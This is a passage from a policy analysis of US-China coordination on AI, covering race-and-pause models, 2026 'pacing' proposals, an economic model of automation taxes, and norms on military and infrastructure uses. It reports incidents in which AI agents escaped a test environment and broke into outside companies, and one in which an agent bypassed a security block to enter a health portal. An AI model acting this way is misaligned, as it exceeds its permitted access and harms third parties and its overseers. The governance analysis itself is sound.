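Finally, governments act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues cite several signs that perceptions are changing, including the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, the first global AI safety summit later that year, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity. They also count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of rising concern, but his successor revoked it, so the trend in policy is less steady than they suggest. The polls are also American and don't measure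 what Chinese leaders believe.

### Why Beijing might want restraint

The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing has a self-interested reason for restraint. The Chinese Communist Party's main concern is staying in power, and it has gone to great lengths to suppress internal threats to its rule. An uncontrolled AI system that caused chaos across the country could be another. The Center thinks the party probably trusts its own control over Chinese companies and worries more that an American company will rush out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. President Xi has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control.

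This gives Beijing a reason to want American restraint, but less clearly a reason to slow down itself. Suppose a state in the worked example considered its own racing perfectly safe and only its rival's dangerous. Racing would then be better for it than pausing at every value of C. If the rival were racing, a larger C would even strengthen the case for racing, because winning would prevent the careless rival from finishing first.

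Some Americans who worry about AI safety reason similarly about China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI development and deployment. Fear of losing control of AI leads to mutual restraint only if each government believes it could lose control of its own systems too.

Brundage and Werner also warn that if Chinese leaders came to regard American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, they might cut corners on safety, merge the country's AI sector into one national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Writing in April 2025, they did not think Beijing had reached that point. Rendall and colleagues likewise wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warned Washington against provoking it.

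### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents of its own. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

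These incidents are better evidence about how likely a loss of control is than about how bad the worst case would be, and both matter in the model.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, and the total passed 1,300 within a week. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), which governments could then use if they ever had to. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the letter did not define the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

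Amodei based his September call for slower development on the summer's incidents and on AI's growing role in building its own successors, which he thought could outrun people's ability to understand the results. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like that of employees, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
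3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the proposal within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction.

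At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to control the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence until companies prove their safeguards.

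Amodei's plan is much milder than the moratorium in the model. He considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In the model's terms, he thinks C and W are both high, so he wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead.

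Anthropic's conduct shows how much less a company will do alone. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that fears losing customers to competitors can reasonably prefer that a long wait apply to everyone rather than to itself alone.

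David Sacks made his charge of "regulatory capture" because he thinks large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the plan's audits and similar requirements, but start-ups cannot. He also thinks these requirements would work especially badly for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

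The dispute partly depends on whom the law would cover. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the rules as applying to frontier AI companies. If a law covered only those companies, most start-ups would avoid the costs Sacks describes, but the dangers of small models would remain. Sacks's charge applies least to the 60 to 90 day wait, because the wait would hold back the leading firms and give those behind them time to catch up.

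In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection, agreeing that an unregulated commercial race is dangerous but not wanting the industry to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his first proposal. This is a reason for governments to write and enforce the rules, as they would under Amodei's November plan.

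None of these American rules would bind Chinese companies. The Center for American Progress addressed that gap before the September talks with five proposals for the two governments:

1. Set up the "AI red phone".
2. Define the "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require them to slow development.
3. Start the working group on pacing and announce a date for its next meeting.
4. Declare that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI.
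5. Have the two presidents issue a joint statement about the danger of losing control.

The definition in the second proposal borrows from China Central Television's call to distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". If the governments could agree on that distinction, Beijing would have less reason to treat every American safety proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The Center also recommends that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the OpenAI incident and answer questions. That could lead Beijing to see the danger as greater, though it might equally confirm a belief that the danger comes from the United States.

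The proposal to publish safety research depends least on trust. The Center argues that the United States could benefit even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers might build the methods into models that people all over the world download. The Center would share only research on alignment and control. Publishing ways to make models more capable would help a rival catch up, and in Armstrong's model, knowing about the other side's progress encourages risk-taking most when the race is close.

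## The case for coordinating automation to protect jobs

When a firm replaces workers with AI, it keeps the savings. The workers then spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Competing firms may therefore automate faster than is best for all of them together. If the same is true between countries, governments have a reason to slow automation jointly.

### Why competing firms automate too much

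Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn this argument into a mathematical model. In an industry of N identical firms, each firm chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. One worker does each task, so the share of tasks automated is also the share of workers dismissed. The central result follows in five steps:

1. A task costs w if a worker does it and c if AI does it, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates.
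2. A dismissed worker recovers a share η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales.
3. The firms share the industry's sales equally. The firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N of the loss, and its rivals bear the rest.
4. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs kα.
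5. A firm stops when that cost equals its own gain, so it automates (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate (s − ℓ)/k.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the result with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. The saving s is then 0.70, and the lost demand ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. If k is 1 and there are so many firms that ℓ/N is close to zero, competing firms automate 70 per cent of their tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for them jointly. These figures are not estimates for any real industry.

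In the model, if every firm automates a share α, profit per task changes by (s − ℓ)α − α²/2 compared with no automation. At 35 per cent this is a gain of 0.061. At 70 per cent it is zero, so the firms dismiss twice as many people as at 35 per cent and earn no more than they did with no automation. Workers' total income falls to 51 per cent of its original level, compared with 76 per cent if the firms had stopped at 35.

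Firms automate too much even if they foresee the lost sales. A firm cannot influence how much its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales, so its most profitable level of automation is the same whatever they do. More competition widens the gap between that level and the best level for the industry, because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales lost through its own layoffs. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it stops at the level that is best for the industry.

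Better AI can widen the gap too. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating faster, but those gains cancel out once all the firms have automated.

### Why a tax works where other policies do not

A policy can slow automation only if it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income raises spending by the same amount whether or not the firm automates that task. A tax on profits takes the same percentage of profit whatever the firm chooses, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. Firms in the example would still automate 70 per cent under either policy.

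Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation slightly, because they spend some of it on the industry's products. But most of that spending goes to other firms. According to the model's formula, if ten firms gave their workers all their profits, automation would fall only from 66.5 to 63.6 per cent.

Retraining also narrows the gap, but by raising the jointly best level of automation. If it helped workers recover 50 per cent of their lost wages instead of 30 per cent, ℓ would fall to 0.25 and the jointly best level would rise to 45 per cent. Firms would still automate 70 per cent, but the layoffs would do less damage.

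The firms could also agree among themselves to automate less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect such an agreement to fail because each firm gains by breaking it and cannot see how much of its rivals' work AI is doing. Automation is also hard to reverse, so retaliation would come too late.

A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task makes every firm pay for the losses it causes others. With many firms, the tax is 0.35, about a third of the wage, and it reduces automation to 35 per cent, the jointly best level. If the government spends the revenue on retraining and the retraining succeeds, the tax can fall over time.

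Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only this tax closes the gap, but they compare just six policies and judge them by this one harm. They also expect tax authorities to be able to measure automation from payroll records, purchasing audits and compulsory reports. That seems easier when a firm lays people off than when it decides not to hire. If a bank uses a model instead of recruiting a junior analyst, it dismisses nobody, and an inspector would have to work out that the bank would otherwise have hired someone.

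### The same logic applied to working hours

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives five conditions for recognising traps of this kind:

1. Several decision-makers act independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
3. Each does better by seeking an advantage, whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
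5. Agreements to hold back are difficult to enforce.

Conditions 3 and 4 describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Dasdan proves that together they lead everyone to seek an advantage in a single round. The proof does not use Condition 5, and Dasdan only hypothesizes that such traps persist.

Dasdan's main application is to working hours. Suppose a new technology raises productivity by half. A firm can cut hours by a third and make as much as before, or keep its hours and make 50 per cent more. Ten equal firms share a fixed market revenue of 100, and each spends 2 on costs that vary with hours, such as energy. Pay does not change. One firm's profit, before wages, is then:

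| | The other nine cut hours | The other nine expand output |
|---|---|---|
| **It cuts hours** | 8.67 | 5.56 |
| **It expands output** | 12.29 | 8.00 |

Every firm expands, profits fall from 8.67 to 8.00, and workers get no extra free time. Dasdan proves this only for hours and conjectures that it also holds for wages and job security.

If the firms face the same choice repeatedly, they can threaten to return to expansion when anyone breaks an agreement. A firm that expands alone gains 3.62 once, then loses 0.67 in every later round because the agreement has broken down. Even if rivals always detect a breach, the threat works only if each firm values the next round's profit at least 84 per cent as much as this round's.

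The same test gives a more hopeful result for the layoff example. If the firms choose between automating 35 and 70 per cent, the gain from one breach equals the loss from one round without cooperation. If breaches are always detected, a firm needs to value the next round only half as much as this one to keep cooperating. But if rivals notice just one breach in ten, the figure rises to 91 per cent. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to cooperation here than the gain from a breach.

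Dasdan also applies the five conditions to AI development, but in this case argues for Conditions 3 and 4 without deriving them from a model. Dasdan also accepts that the AI race may be a trust game. To compare the severity of different problems, Dasdan uses a "Tragedy Index", which grades each condition from 10 (low) to 10,000 (extreme) and is the fifth root of the product of the five grades. The most advanced AI scores 3,981, climate change 1,000 and working hours 251.

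The index is a weak guide to which problems governments can solve. The grades are Dasdan's own judgements, and AI would score the same as climate change if each of its three "extreme" grades were one step lower. The score also rises with the benefit from cooperation, although a larger benefit can make cooperation easier to sustain.

### Objections to the model

New jobs may absorb the displaced workers. If those jobs pay as much as the old ones, ℓ is zero and firms automate the right amount. If they pay more, firms automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, but they accept that the effect may be too small to detect if new jobs appear quickly.

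This uncertainty makes a high tax risky. Suppose a government sets the tax at 0.35 when workers in fact recover 80 per cent of their wages. The best level of automation would be 60 per cent, but firms would automate only 35 per cent with the tax and 70 per cent without it. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best level, so the tax does about six times as much damage as leaving firms alone. In a market with many firms, a tax does more good than harm only if it is less than twice the correct rate. This favours starting with a low tax.

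Owners also spend their profits, though the basic model assumes they spend nothing on the industry's products. If fitting AI to tasks cost nothing, the harm would disappear once owners spent a share ℓ/s of their profits on those products. In the example, that share is half, the same as the share of income that workers spend on them, but wealthy people usually save more of their income than workers do.

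But the model covers only one industry. Profits that owners spend elsewhere, or invest in data centres, support sales and jobs in other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model of the whole economy to show a larger problem, because layoffs reduce spending everywhere. Such a model would also include owners' spending across the economy, so it might show a smaller problem instead.

A more serious difficulty is that the basic model leaves out what buyers gain from cheaper goods. In that model, firms produce the same quantity however much they automate. When spending falls, prices fall until everything sells, so buyers get the same goods for less money, and part of what the firms lose is a gain to buyers. Dasdan's model also omits buyers, although the ten firms that expand sell 50 per cent more for the same total revenue, so prices fall by a third.

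Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates the real gains when AI raises output. The omission matters so much that, with their figures, a government that valued a worker's income half as much as an owner's profit would ban automation altogether. Few people would accept a ban on every useful machine. Lower prices weaken the claim that everyone loses from rapid automation, but they do little for a person who has lost most of a salary.

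### From firms to governments

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not model governments, but their formula for a group of firms could be extended to them. In the model, a group of M of the N firms takes M/N of the lost demand into account. A government resembles such a group, except that it can compel its members to comply. In that extension, a government that wants to maximise its own economy's profits will choose an automation level of (s − hℓ)/k, where h is the share of the lost demand that falls on that economy.

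The table gives the results when every government follows the same policy, with the figures used above.

| Share of lost demand counted, h | Automation | Gain in profit per task | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (competing firms, no policy)** | 70% | 0.000 | 51% |
| **0.5** | 53% | 0.046 | 63% |
| **0.85** | 40% | 0.060 | 72% |
| **1 (all governments together)** | 35% | 0.061 | 76% |

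At h = 0.85, governments that act separately close 85 per cent of the gap between 70 and 35. They also recover about 98 per cent of the lost profit, because the last few points of excess automation reduce profit only slightly. An international agreement could therefore add very little.

No published estimate of h exists for the United States or China, but trade figures suggest that 0.85 is reasonable for both. Imports equal about a seventh of output in the United States and a little over a sixth in China. If displaced workers would have spent their money in the same proportions, foreign firms bear roughly 15 per cent of the lost demand. The foreign share is higher for electronics, which people often buy from abroad, than for haircuts or hospital care.

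The share of the lost demand that falls on the rival country is smaller still. In 2024 the United States bought Chinese goods worth about 1.5 per cent of American output. If Washington counted Chinese firms' losses as well as American ones, its preferred level of automation would fall by only half a percentage point. Lost demand alone therefore gives the two governments almost no reason to bargain. A government that also cares about its workers' incomes has more reason to act, but it can help them without a foreign partner.

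### Leakage and competition for markets

The stronger reasons to coordinate arise when one country taxes automation and others do not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that such a tax could push adoption offshore. Suppose the government with h = 0.85 charges the tax it prefers, about 0.30 per task, and a firm can run the same AI through an office abroad for an extra 0.10. The firm will move the work, so the government will collect nothing and the workers will still lose their jobs.

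The government can tax automation at no more than 0.10 without driving the automated work abroad. That leaves automation at 60 per cent, above the 40 per cent the government wanted. If the other countries matched the government's tax, firms would save nothing by moving the work.

A firm that stays in the country must compete with foreign firms that do not pay the tax. Under the model's cost formula, a foreign rival that automates 70 per cent of its tasks has an average cost of about 0.76 per task. The taxed firm automates 40 per cent, and its average cost is 0.80 before tax and 0.92 after. Its costs are 22 per cent higher than its rival's, or 6 per cent higher if the government returns the revenue to firms. Dasdan cites evidence from Finland, where exposure to international trade led to the closure of plants that paid a large share of their income to workers, despite centralised wage bargaining.

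Competition with foreign firms for market share gives governments their own reason to allow too much automation. Within a country, one firm's gain in market share is another's loss, but a government may welcome gains taken from foreign firms. If two governments loosen their rules on automation to win markets from each other, they can end up with the same market shares and more displaced workers.

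An agreement could prevent that, unless the two countries are in deadlock over the pace of deployment. They would be in deadlock if Beijing expected China to win the contest through its strength in industrial deployment, however many jobs each country lost.

### Which taxes firms can avoid

How much activity a tax drives abroad depends on what the government taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain, where foreign companies own the AI and local firms send about 13 per cent of national output abroad in licence fees.

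| Policy in the simulation | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| **No new tax** | 0.0% | 69% |
| **15% tax on income from robots** | 1.5% | 64% |
| **10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country** | 3.7% | 51% |
| **30% tax on licence fees as they leave** | 4.0% | 40% |

Corporation tax misses the fees that firms pay to foreign AI companies, because firms deduct them as a cost before calculating their profits. A robot tax reaches machines inside the country but not the foreign company's income from its models. The levy on AI revenue works wherever the company keeps its servers, because it depends on where the customers are. The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking of these taxes. Wossnig assumes fees of the size expected in a mature AI market rather than today's, and a 30 per cent tax on them would exceed what tax treaties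 usually allow.

Unlike Britain, the United States and China have major AI companies of their own. Wossnig finds that a country which owns its AI can tax the profits through ordinary taxes on wealth and capital. But it also runs a greater risk of driving the companies' activity to places with lower taxes. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, therefore have the strongest reason to fear this leakage.

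Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the use of AI models. The tax would be payable in the user's country, so moving a data centre abroad would not avoid it. According to Wossnig, American critics object that a token tax would subsidise foreign models. That objection is fair if the tax applies only to American providers, but a tax on all AI use sold to American users would treat Chinese models the same way.

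The proposed tax has two gaps as a way to protect jobs. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses so as not to discourage investment, so an insurer that replaced its claims staff with a model would not pay the tax. They also recognise that a company could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own machines, but leave this problem to future research.

The rates under discussion are also too low to prevent many layoffs, even without the exemption. Wossnig lists a 10 per cent surcharge suggested by Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo and a 3 per cent levy on revenue suggested by Amodei. In the layoff example, AI costs 0.30 per task, so a 10 per cent surcharge adds 0.03 and lowers automation from 70 to 67 per cent. Lowering it to 35 per cent would take a surcharge of about 117 per cent. Many companies would then run their own models to avoid the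 surcharge, and a nurse who used AI to write up notes would pay the same rate as an employer who used it to replace someone. Token taxes are better suited to raising money for displaced workers than to slowing displacement.

Taxes on computing are easier to escape. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that taxing the electricity or water that data centres use could push computation offshore. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Irwin and colleagues point out that under a tax on the number of calculations, a developer who halves the calculations a task needs also halves the tax, even though the AI replaces just as much human work.

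Other economists want to use taxes to share the gains from automation rather than slow it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, favour taxing capital, including computers and robots, to fund payments to everyone, or giving everyone a stake in that capital. They expect capital to receive most of the income in an economy where AI can do all essential work. Such a policy needs no agreement on the pace of deployment, though governments might still compete to attract capital.

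The main options differ in how firms could avoid them and in whether they discourage layoffs:

| What the government taxes | Where the tax is due | How a firm could avoid it | Does it discourage layoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each automated task** | Where the employer operates | Move the work abroad | Yes, directly |
| **Sales of AI to users** | Where the user is | Run its own model | Only if business use is included |
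| **Computing or electricity** | Where the data centre is | Use a data centre abroad | Slightly, by making AI dearer |
| **Company profits** | Where the company reports them | Shift profits through licence fees | No |

The automation tax discourages layoffs best, but it gives employers a reason to move work abroad. A tax on AI sales gives them much less reason to do so, but it applies to useful and harmful uses alike.

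### Charging at the border

A government can also protect an automation tax without waiting for its rivals to adopt one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a border adjustment like those in climate policy. The government charges imports the tax their makers would have paid if they had produced domestically, and it can refund the tax on exports. In the example, a foreign firm that automates 70 per cent of its tasks would owe 0.21 per task at the border. Its total cost would be about 0.97, slightly above the domestic firm's 0.92, so it would also have a reason to automate less.

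Measuring the use of AI abroad would be difficult. Officials can estimate the carbon emitted in making a tonne of steel, but they would struggle to find out how many tasks AI performed in a foreign office that has no duty to report to them. A flat charge on each type of product would be simpler and would protect domestic firms, but a foreign firm would pay the same however many people it dismissed.

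The other state might also treat the charge as a tariff and retaliate. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that kept their digital services taxes, which fell largely on American companies. They suggest that a coalition such as the European Union could resist this pressure better than a single country.

An agreement between the United States and China would remove the danger of retaliation between them, and neither would have to worry about losing work to the other. Firms could still move work to a third country. But if the two largest economies both taxed imports from countries without an automation tax, those countries would have a reason to introduce one and keep the revenue. The global minimum tax on company profits is meant to spread in the same way.

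## The case for agreeing on dangerous uses and leaving the pace alone

Many specialists on US-China relations would let both countries train and deploy AI as fast as they like, and seek agreement only on a short list of uses that could start a war or arm a terrorist. This would ask much less of the two governments than a pause in development or a shared tax on automation. In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Zhang Rui (2026) argues that the two countries need rules for managing their competition, not for stopping it.

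Either country could accept such limits without falling behind. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank, would have the two countries compete on capabilities and cooperate only on harms that cross borders. If a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, the damage stays local and each country can handle it under its own laws. But a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers people everywhere, whichever country trained it.

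The two sides also need little trust to agree on the limits, because each would want some of them even if the other refused. Suppose two rivals each let a computer launch nuclear weapons, and each computer has a 1 per cent chance a year of launching because of a false alarm. The chance of at least one accidental launch within thirty years is 45 per cent. If one country requires an officer to approve any launch, and the officer catches nine false alarms in ten, the chance falls to 28 per cent. If both countries do so, it falls to 6 per cent.

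Both governments also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. In the interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan, 2026), Brookings scholar Kyle Chan says the two governments can reduce this danger without compromising their national interests.

Accidents also endanger both countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gathering medical data hit a security block, bypassed it on its own and broke into a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to China Central Television's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). OpenAI apologised in September. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether an American company had lost control of its software or the US government had attacked them.

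### Proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have held unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019 and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026. They have also published three reports on terminology, which could help if officials have to discuss an "autonomous" attack quickly. Writers for the two institutions differ over how much their governments should attempt.

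MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, ask for the least cooperation. They want US and Chinese government experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a few dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would bargain or make its safety measures depend on the other's. They advise against seeking even shared norms, and would consider red lines only after the two countries had rebuilt some trust.

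Chan goes further and proposes common but non-binding guidelines for deploying frontier models. Without them, a criminal who gets no help from an American model can turn to a Chinese one, or the reverse. Chan also wants the governments to share limited information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts attackers tried.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and an agreed set of protected infrastructure. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, which also published Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In that collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a military channel only for finding out whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real and whether it is spreading.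 Before discussing blame, officials would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how sure they were of its source and what they had done to contain it.

Official documents suggest some common ground for such talks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. It found strong overlap in concern about unreliable systems and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities. The two countries agreed less about how to govern AI than about its risks. The American material relied heavily on President Biden's now-revoked order on AI safety, so the findings better reflect what specialists in the two countries worried about in 2024 than current American policy.

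### Which limits could hold

A use of AI can be militarily useful without being destabilising. Software that plans fuel deliveries strengthens an army without making an accidental war much more likely, whereas software that can open fire by itself may strengthen an army and also make such a war much more likely.

A norm against a destabilising use is more likely to hold if governments gain little by breaking it and if others would notice a breach. The table starts with the norm most likely to hold.

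| Use | What a breach would look like | Who would notice | Temptation to break the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines in nuclear command** | A system can launch without a human order | Probably nobody outside, except through spying | Low, unless a state fears losing its weapons in a first strike |
| **Help to terrorists and criminals** | A government tolerates a model that gives usable help with weapons or cyberattacks | Anyone who tests a public model | Low for governments, higher for companies |
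| **Autonomous major military action** | Drones attack a warship without an officer's approval | The victim sees the attack but not who or what ordered it | High when speed decides a battle |
| **Attacks on critical infrastructure** | AI agents shut down a power grid, or hide in it for later use | The operator or a security company, perhaps months later | High, because hidden access is useful in war |

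### Machines in nuclear command

In their November 2024 declaration, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as MacCarthy and Schonander quote them. China Central Television describes the commitment in nearly the same words and reports that both presidents also affirmed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each country had its own reasons to keep people in control, so neither's restraint depended on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. The norm is fairly stable because a government that wants human control anyway has no reason to cheat.

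The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI may still analyse satellite images, rank warnings and recommend a response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic and that both sides should consider AI's possible benefits there. Sun would instead divide these systems into steps, assess the risk at each one and look for red lines that both sides could accept.

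Without such detail, a country could keep its promise and still lose most of the protection. In the example above, suppose both countries require an officer's approval, but the officers have come to trust the computers and catch only one false alarm in ten. The thirty-year risk then falls only from 45 to 42 per cent.

### Help to terrorists and criminals

Neither government wants a terrorist to have a biological weapon, and each can test the other's public models for dangerous answers. After the September talks, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the next round would aim to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

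Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents asked how much a model would add to an attacker's ability to build a weapon. The closest Chinese test treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same broad category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing certain questions but fail the American one by helping with the same work when it is described differently. Chan's proposal for shared definitions addresses this difference.

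Models that anyone can download and alter are harder to cover, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are like this. They recommend joint work on making such models safer but warn Washington not to press China to restrict them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to weaken its companies. A norm could forbid companies to release models with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but it could not ensure that a released model's safeguards stayed in place.

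### Autonomous major military action

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.

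The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. A drone that shot down another drone without human approval would violate the first but perhaps not the others. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

China's official account of the meeting does not mention it. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the report by the state news agency Xinhua, 杨 and 王 (2026) write that Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. They attribute this view to Xi, not to both presidents, and do not mention military decisions. They do report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability".

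The presidents may have reached an oral understanding that Beijing chose not to publish, so Xinhua's silence is not a denial. But the silence would make any such understanding harder to enforce, because if Washington complained of a breach, Beijing could reply that it had never made the promise. Denying the 2024 statement would be much harder, since both governments described it in similar terms.

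The word "involved" is also a problem. According to China Central Television, CNN reported in September that an AI system had led the US military to believe a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. The military was preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. That check prevented the boarding, but the boarding would have complied with Bessent's versions because people were involved throughout.

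Countries would have to give up more under a stricter rule. If one side's drones can choose targets in a second and the other's must wait a minute for an officer, the slower side may lose the battle. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants an "AI-first" fighting force. Qi expects neither country to give up a military advantage in AI on its own initiative, and Chan doubts that either would accept binding limits on its military capabilities at this stage.

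US and Chinese policies still overlap somewhat. A US Defense Department directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. China has called for human control of military AI since at least 2021. The two governments could begin by explaining to each other what their rules require of an officer.

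### Attacks on critical infrastructure

The closest precedent for a norm in cyberspace is a pledge from September 2015. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying for national security.

In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful break-ins by groups based in China. The pledge seemed to be working, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before it was made. FireEye saw other likely causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and pressure from Washington, which had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors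 charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations.

Commercial theft was profitable, so the pledge went against a strong incentive. But private companies could investigate break-ins and publish what they found, an advantage that a norm about nuclear command lacks. Xiao's proposed limits on infrastructure attacks would face a similar incentive, with similar chances of detection. A power company would notice a blackout, but hidden software might stay in its network for months. A spy can also use the same access as an intruder who plans to cause damage.

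AI makes it harder to know whom to blame for an incident abroad. Zhang asks how officials should tell whether an autonomous system malfunctioned or acted for a criminal or a state. The OpenAI agent in Australia shows that such an incident can happen without hostile intent. A ban on deliberate attacks would not cover accidents, so Zhang also wants procedures for reporting them quickly. A norm against shutting down hospitals or power stations in peacetime has a better chance of success than a ban on all intrusion, because the damage is visible and neither government gains much from it short of war.

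### China's conditions

Beijing's suspicion that Washington wants to hold China back has affected official talks from the start. At the first round, in May 2024, American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials protested against American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*.

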